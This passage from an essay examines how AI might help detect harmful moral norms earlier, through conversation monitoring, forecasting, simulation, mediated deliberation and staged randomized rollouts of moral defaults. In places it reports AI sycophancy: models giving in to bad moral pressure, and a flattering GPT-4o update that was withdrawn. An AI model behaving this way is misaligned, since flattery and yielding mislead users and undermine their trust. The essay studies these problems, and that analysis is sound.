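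Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so a company that watched only its ratings would have missed the problem. Sharma and colleagues also found that these conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. They could not tell whether the models were responsible, because the kind of people who gave feedback, or their trust in AI, may also have changed. More conversations would make the trend clearer but would not provide a comparison group, which is also missing when every state adopts a divorce law on the same day.

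Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. Anthropic notes that researchers often asked such questions about smartphones and social media only after these were part of everyday life. An early answer is useful, but it is hard to know what causes what, since unhappiness may change how people use AI.

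Monitoring conversations has two further weaknesses. First, to protect privacy, Huang and colleagues deleted any feature that only one or a few conversations shared. This could remove the first complaints about a new norm, which are bound to be rare. Second, few people outside the AI companies can study the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories hold most of the data. It describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies, though Anthropic still collected the data for them.

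Older records can show when a norm changed. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used language models to label speeches and found that postwar solidarity with migrants has given way to hostility in the last decade. On the finest categories, though, the models scored only 0.33 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A record of what politicians said also may not show whether the change did harm.

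### Forecasting what a norm will do

A reliable forecast would be better than early detection, because people could reject a harmful norm before anyone lived under it. It would also undermine premise 1, that nobody can tell in advance which norms are mistaken.

AI forecasting has improved quickly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of ten professional forecasters from the prediction site Metaculus and the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using different questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. However, the institute had last collected their forecasts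 in 2024.

But the questions in these comparisons resolve quickly. Wilson's ran from May to August 2026, and a typical question from the spring round was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. A forecaster who answers three-month questions can learn from 80 rounds of results in the twenty years it takes to see how one divorce law affected children's adult incomes.

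Researchers might get around this by testing AI on old norms, for example by asking a model to predict, as of 1970, the effects of unilateral divorce. The model's training data probably includes Gruber's research on those effects, so the test would need a model trained only on text from before 1970. Even then, the model would have to make accurate predictions about many old norms before anyone should trust it on a new one. Hanson's plan to steer culture with betting markets has the same difficulty.

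### Trying a norm on simulated people

Simulations might let researchers study twenty years of social change in an afternoon. Researchers write short descriptions of imaginary people, often matched to census data, and ask a language model how each would respond. In some versions, the simulated people also influence one another over time.

Using language models to simulate people works to a limited extent. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced several patterns in how people revise their beliefs. It concludes that researchers still need human data to estimate the size of an effect, and must check each hypothesis and model separately. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) rejects the claim that a crowd of independent simulated people produces realistic distributions of opinion. It also finds that success on one survey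 carries over only weakly to others, and that models can appear to predict individuals when they are recalling their training data.

The most serious weakness of using simulated people to find moral mistakes is that they are too similar to each other. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) notes that such simulations often understate how much opinions vary, and *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) describes the same problem. Suppose a norm benefits 95 people in 100 by one unit each and harms the other five by ten units each. In a simulation where everyone reacts like the average person, each person would gain 0.45 units and nobody would appear to be harmed.

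Longer simulations do not yet solve this. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a system for simulating how societies change over time, but warns that claims about real causes and effects need outside evidence. Its simulated people may also over-represent Western, English-speaking views. For now, simulations are a cheap way to identify harms that researchers should look for in real people, but they cannot show that a norm is safe.

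### Finding contradictions

People might be able to find some moral mistakes without new data, because those mistakes conflict with something they already believe. Several philosophers have proposed an AI "Socratic assistant", which would question people about their moral views and point out inconsistencies, leaving them to decide what to change.

Language models can help find faults in a written set of principles. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models on 300,000 requests that posed hard choices between values. They also used these requests, which are too many for a committee to work through by hand, to look for faults in a company's specification for its models. They found thousands of cases where its principles contradicted one another or were open to different interpretations.

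It's less clear that models reason well enough to question people's moral views. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that models have a lot of moral knowledge and do well when researchers ask in the right way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated a model's moral advice at least as highly as a professional ethicist's, but also evidence that models' verdicts on particular cases can conflict with the principles they endorse. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), earlier research found that models sometimes change their verdict when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning.

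Models also give in easily to pressure on moral questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models and found that, on factual questions, they gave in to pressure towards the right answer about 1.6 times as readily as to pressure towards the wrong one. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, so they hardly distinguished between good and bad corrections. Letting the older model GPT-4o reason at length made it give in to bad moral pressure more often. A Socratic assistant that behaved this way would tend to abandon a sound objection as soon as the user pushed back.

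People may be equally uncritical. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The advice influenced their judgements whether or not it came with an argument. A Socratic assistant is supposed to make people examine reasons, but some users may just notice which answer it seems to favour.

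Even a perfect detector of contradictions would have limited value. Samuel Johnson pointed out in 1775 that Americans were demanding liberty while they owned slaves, and slavery in the United States lasted another ninety years. People can also resolve a contradiction by giving up the correct belief, as many defenders of slavery did when they denied that all men were created equal.

### Helping groups deliberate

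A person who cannot see a problem with a norm may learn about it from someone the norm has hurt. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like this, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026):

1. A small group considers a question, and each person writes an opinion.
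2. One language model drafts four statements that try to capture what the group has in common, and another predicts how strongly members will endorse them.
3. Members criticize the group's statement.
4. The system writes four revised statements that take account of the criticisms and the original opinions.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes research involving 5,734 British residents, whose views converged more with an AI mediator than in discussions without a mediator. More than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Revised statements included minority criticisms.

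Convergence is a strange measure of success if the aim is to find mistakes, since a group can converge on a bad norm. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* attributes a philosophical version of this objection to Volpe, that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The experiment also left out expert testimony, an important source of evidence. Groups of four or five in its virtual citizens' assembly spent about 15 minutes on each question, and they could pool what they already knew but not investigate anything.

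Small groups will often miss a harm that affects few people. India's 1976 campaign sterilized about one person in 75. If sterilized people were as likely to join as anyone else, only about 6 or 7 percent of five-person groups would include one. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes to scale up by splitting, for example, 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and then combining the tables' conclusions. The 1,000 would include about 13 sterilized people, but whether anyone acted on their testimony would depend on how much of it remained after each round of merging. The idea still needs testing in real conditions.

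Getting people to take part may also be hard. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different obstacle, the time it takes to read and write, by letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. But a representative can use only what its owner has told it, and a woman who has just begun to suspect that a norm is hurting her may not have told anyone yet.

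### Would several models share the same blind spot?

Checking whether several companies' models agree is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models shared the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84 percent of its questions right, less than the best single model's 91 percent. At least one model was right on 98 percent of the questions, so the vote rejected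 an available correct answer on about 14 percent of them.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models to forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation *r*, averaging them is worth

*n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

independent forecasters. Three models at 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2, and three people at 0.2 about 2.1.

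The contrast is probably too strong. Spiro measured each error as the distance between a forecast and a yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, although neither had influenced the other. So part of the 0.77 correlation reflects events that were hard to predict. Spiro's other finding may matter more for morals. The models' errors followed a pattern that human forecasters had shown before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that models learned people's biases from their writing.

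*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgment directly by giving people and models 500 short moral cases. Leading models from three companies matched the majority human verdict about 88 percent of the time. In one set of cases, the people and models also chose from a list of principles, such as harm or honesty, to explain why an act was wrong. The researchers scored the overlap between two sets of reasons from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). It averaged 0.69 between leading models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. Only five people took part, so the human figure is rough. But someone who consults three models about a new norm will probably get much the same reasons from each, and all three may miss a harm that falls under a different principle.

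Combining different models partly remedies this problem. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that the correlation between errors fell from 0.68, when researchers asked one model repeatedly, to 0.47, when they combined models from different families. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues got the best forecasts by combining accurate models that were unlike one another. But models from different families don't always make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family shared just as many errors with the model it was checking as a checker from the same family did.

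Using a mix of models cannot recover evidence that was never recorded. If every model in 1840 had been trained on American newspapers and the records of Congress, they would all have learned a great deal about slavery from slaveholders and very little from slaves.

### How much sooner?

A harmful norm ends only after four delays, and AI can shorten some of them much more than others.

| Delay | What AI could change | Front sleeping | Easier divorce |
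|---|---|---|---|
| Until the harm occurs | Nothing | Months | About 20 years for effects on children's adult lives |
| Until someone measures it | A great deal, if records and a comparison group exist | 18 years from the second study to the first overview, perhaps cut to one | 11 years from the 1990 census to a published summary, perhaps cut to two |
| Until people believe it | Uncertain, and could get longer | Most parents changed soon after the publicity | Researchers still disagree |
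| Until they give up the norm | Probably little | A few years for most parents | Not applicable unless people decide it was a mistake |

The reductions in the table are guesses, but even generous ones leave a long wait when the harm is slow to appear. Cutting nine years from the measurement would reduce the delay between California's 1970 divorce law and the 2001 summary of Gruber's findings from 31 years to 22. In the earlier model of how a norm spreads, the shorter delay would lower the share of people who hold the norm when the harm is discovered from 54 to 32 percent if the adoption rate is 0.1 a year. At a rate of 1 a year, nearly everyone would hold it by then with either delay.

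AI could sometimes help researchers detect a norm's harm sooner by finding early signs of it. If children's marks at eight predict their incomes at 25, researchers could check the marks instead of waiting to see their incomes. But researchers can learn which early signs to trust only from people who have already grown up, and a new norm may harm children in ways that don't affect their marks.

AI therefore helps most with harms that appear quickly. If front sleeping had spread at a rate of 1 a year and AI had helped people recognize the danger within a year, about one baby in eight would have been sleeping that way by then. The argument about AI and moral norms is mainly about harms that appear slowly, where measurement makes up less of the total delay.

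AI could also help people accept the evidence, since it can be very persuasive. But it can produce equally fluent arguments for the harmful norm, and it may have helped spread that norm. If people learn that a company's model caused a problem, they may not believe a report from the same company's model that the problem is over.

Whether a society gives up a norm often depends more on power than on information. Sara Rosas Garcia already knew what sterilization would do to her daughter when she went to court to stop it. She needed one more vote to win, and better records, forecasts or simulations would not have given it to her.

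## Can new moral defaults be tested before everyone has them?

The Gambia introduced a hepatitis B vaccine between 1986 and 1990. Researchers divided the country into 40 areas that started one at a time, so infants in the later areas formed a comparison group. *Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B* (Peto, Mendy and colleagues, 2014) reports infection rates about twenty years later. Among those whose vaccination records the team could find, 12.4 percent of the unvaccinated carried the virus, compared with 0.8 percent of the fully vaccinated.

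An AI company could release a new moral default in much the same way:

1. Choose communities whose members deal mostly with one another, and record what people there think and how they are doing.
2. Pick at random which communities get the new default first.
3. Keep the old default in the others, while giving everyone the same improvements to the rest of the model.
4. Compare the two groups on dates fixed in advance, then extend the new default, wait longer or withdraw it.

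*Policy changes should be rolled out gradually*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes something similar for laws. It reviews ten recent British Acts of Parliament and judges that three would suit a random trial perfectly and five more would with some difficulty.

### How many people would a trial need?

The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose half of people think an unhappy couple should stay together for their children, and a new default might raise that to 51 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of size *d*, each group needs

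*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²*

people, where 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 from the 80 percent. With *d* at 0.01, that is about 40,000 people per group.

The formula treats each person's opinion as independent of everyone else's. But norms pass between neighbours, so the company would have to assign whole communities together, and people in one community resemble each other. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the sample by

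*1 + (m − 1) × ICC*

Here *m* is the number of people in each community, and *ICC*, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike people in the same community are. In this example, an ICC of 0.01 means that support typically varies by about five percentage points from one community to another. With 1,000 people in each community, even an ICC that small raises the required sample elevenfold, to about 440,000 people per group.

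Two groups of that size would be less than a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users. Finding 880 separate communities would be harder. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that adding people to each community eventually stops helping. Each group needs more communities than the uncorrected sample size multiplied by the ICC, which here is 40,000 × 0.01, or 400.

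| Communities per group | People needed in each | Total people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 400 or fewer | No number is enough | — |
| 410 | 3,960 | 1.6 million |
| 440 | 990 | 436,000 |
| 500 | 396 | 198,000 |
| 800 | 99 | 79,000 |

Countries would therefore be poor units for a trial. With 100 countries per group and the same ICC, a trial could not detect a shift much smaller than two points, however many users it included. Moral views also differ more between countries than between towns. If support varied by 20 points from country to country, the smallest detectable shift would be about eight points. Measuring opinion before the release would help, because researchers could then compare changes instead of levels.

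A company could avoid needing many of these extra people by assigning individuals instead of whole communities. Some people in the comparison group would pick up the new norm from friends, but *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) points out that this leakage predictably makes the difference between the groups look smaller. Allowing for leakage often takes fewer extra people than assigning whole communities does. If leakage cut the difference by 30 percent, about 82,000 people per group would be enough.

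Such a trial would mostly show what the default does to the people who use it. The effect that matters for a moral norm is the total effect, including its effect on people who don't use the default. Hemming and Taljaard accept whole-community trials when researchers want to measure that total effect, as with vaccines that also protect the neighbours of vaccinated people.

Larger shifts are much easier to detect. To detect a five-point shift, each group would need about 18 communities of 1,000 people, or slightly more after a correction for the small number of communities. Rare harms are much harder to detect. If a terrible harm affects one person in 10,000 each year and the new default makes it a fifth more common, a one-year trial would need about 4.3 million people per group, even before correcting for the grouping of people into communities. A trial designed to detect changes in opinion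 could easily miss that increase.

### What a short trial misses

Online companies already run thousands of randomized trials a year, but few last long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, puts the typical length at three days to three months.

Most of them thought that an effect rarely changes direction later. In 200 trials at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. But two months is also a short time, and the exceptions are worrying. Facebook once switched off some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Flattery from a chatbot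 could easily have the same effect, making users more active at first and less active later.

Companies try to avoid the delay by predicting long-run effects from early signs. Sigerson and colleagues say that nobody can check such a prediction without some long trials, and that a sign that works for one kind of change may mislead for another. Statisticians are developing methods for staged releases whose results arrive after the trial has closed. *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects in Stepped-Wedge Trials with Administratively Censored Outcomes* (2026) simulates a case where a sign at 30 days stands in for a result at 12 months, whereas the result for a marriage norm might take twenty years.

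A longer trial has its own problems. In The Gambia, the researchers could match infancy records to only 28 percent of the young adults they recruited. An AI company would also keep changing its models, so after five years the trial would compare two long series of updates. Holding only the moral default fixed would be better, but it may be hard to improve a model in other ways without also changing its advice about marriage.

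Researchers in The Gambia could keep comparing the two groups long after every new baby was getting the vaccine, because hepatitis B rarely becomes chronic in people who catch it after childhood. They needed that time because the study's main question was whether vaccination prevents liver cancer in adults. *Hepatitis B serology testing and vaccination for Gambian healthcare workers* says the final results were expected to take 30 to 35 years, and according to *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, researchers had still not reported the cancer results in 2022. With a moral default, most of the comparison ends once every community has it, though researchers could still compare people by how long they had lived with it.

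Delaying a good default also does harm. In the Gambian study, 65,774 infants went unvaccinated. If the infection rates that Peto and colleagues found applied to all of them, about 7,600 became carriers who would have been protected by the vaccine. But the vaccine was expensive then, which limited how many children any country could reach. Copying a moral default costs almost nothing, so a company would need a better reason than expense to withhold one it believed in.

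### Who agrees to the trial, and who decides what to measure?

Hemming and Taljaard warn researchers never to assign whole communities as a way to avoid asking individuals for consent. A town council might agree on behalf of its residents, but the guidelines *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* say not to confuse a gatekeeper's permission with participants' consent. Even residents who switched their own chatbot back to the old default could not opt out of their neighbours' new expectations of them.

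Full disclosure might also spoil the trial, since people are harder to persuade when they know a chatbot is trying to do so. A company could announce a trial and publish the details afterwards, but then people would be consenting to something they did not understand.

These objections are real, but they apply even more strongly to how companies release models now. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to send the flattering version of GPT-4o to all of its users in two days. If companies needed consent to run a trial but not to release a model to everyone at once, they would have a reason to avoid trials.

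What a trial measures matters as much as how it is designed, as OpenAI learned after users in its small trial liked the version being tested. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that AI companies' trials probably track mainly whether people keep using the product, because benefit to users is harder to measure and less closely tied to quarterly earnings. A company that judged a staged release this way could have strong statistical evidence that users stay and still approve a harmful default.

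Outsiders, including people the new norm might hurt, could choose some of the outcomes. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, similarly want a wide range of people, not only developers, to help decide what a model should aim for. But testing more outcomes produces more false alarms. With 20 unrelated outcomes and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a harmless default has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one test. A stricter threshold fixes this but nearly doubles the number of communities needed.

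Someone also has to act on the results. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with MIT researchers. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may not have been the cause. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company set the idea aside. It returned to the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

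Competition discourages AI companies from testing new defaults slowly. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable* reports that the company wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. A company under that pressure is unlikely to keep a popular default from half its users for a year, let alone twenty. Politicians also have reasons to avoid slow rollouts. *Policy changes should be rolled out gradually* acknowledges that ministers want quick results, and that a new government can more easily cancel a policy that isn't yet nationwide. A law that made every AI company stage its releases would remove the competitive disadvantage, but it would also let officials decide which changes in moral advice needed a trial.

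### Letting communities keep different defaults

A trial preserves variation only until it ends. Another approach is to never have a single default. After withdrawing the update that made its model flatter users, OpenAI acknowledged that one default could not suit all its users.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree about morals given enough time and information. They think AI should fit the norms of the setting it works in, and they want different communities to shape the systems they use "while respecting broader societal constraints". Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share control. One company could still supply the underlying model and its basic safety rules, and others could adapt it for each community.

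They want to keep the peace between people who disagree, not to find out who is mistaken. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who thought moral progress was more like sewing a quilt than like seeing a deep truth more clearly. Someone can accept this and still care about moral mistakes, because people can observe harm, rejection and a society's decline without agreeing on a final moral theory. Communities with different AI systems would provide comparison groups even if nobody had designed them for that purpose.

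Their system could fail to correct mistakes because the AI would learn what is appropriate from approval and disapproval. In a village that punished parents for leaving their daughters' feet unbound, it would learn to recommend foot-binding. Only the "broader societal constraints" could prevent this, and whoever wrote those would be setting a moral default for everyone.

In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd wants communities to decide for themselves whether and how to adopt AI. "Amistics" is the novelist Neal Stephenson's word for a culture's choices about which technologies to live with. The Amish make these choices deliberately, and their communities reach somewhat different answers. Boyd thinks such choices work best in groups, since a child finds it easier to go without a phone if her friends don't have one either.

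Boyd also proposes a separate AI system for each moral tradition, such as one for Orthodox Jews and another for classical liberals. Human representatives of the traditions would guide conversations between these systems. A chatbot would decline to answer some moral questions until it knew which tradition the user wanted the answer from. That would remove the default on those questions, at least for people who have a tradition. But many people have none, or have two that disagree, and a woman who is starting to doubt her church may not want an answer from any tradition.

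Communities that choose their own AI would also be hard to compare, because a town that turns down chatbots probably already differs from its neighbours in religion, income and much else. Researchers would have to rely on the dates when communities changed their choice, just as they used the dates when divorce laws changed. But communities' different choices could last for decades, long enough for slow harms to appear.

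### When a community shuts the door

AI could make separate communities too isolated. Parents who want to keep their children away from mainstream culture now have to check books, find like-minded families and often accept worse teaching. An AI system could write any number of novels that fit the parents' beliefs, teach calculus as well as a good school and read every message a child sends. Isolation would then take much less effort and harm the children's education less, so more groups might choose it.

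Variation among communities corrects moral mistakes only if people can see how other communities live and can leave their own. If a community's members never hear how others live, and the community also controls what outsiders hear about it, neither group can learn from the other, even though the variety would look healthy from outside. Some insulation is still useful because it slows the copying of untested norms.

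One compromise is to let a community decide what its AI recommends, but not let it make the AI withhold information. A religious community's assistant could advise a couple to stay married, but it would still answer accurately if the wife asked how divorced women fare elsewhere or how to get legal help. It would not report such questions to her husband or her minister. Independent statisticians would record illness, schooling and departures in every community. If few people left, the illness and schooling records would help show how people there were doing.

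Some communities would see this compromise as an attack, because they believe exposure to the outside world is itself harmful. They would have a point, since a right to information and to leave is also a moral norm, and the compromise would impose it on every community at once. The argument for making an exception for this norm is that people living under a harmful norm would otherwise have little chance of discovering the harm or escaping it, though children would still depend on their parents to let them ask for information.
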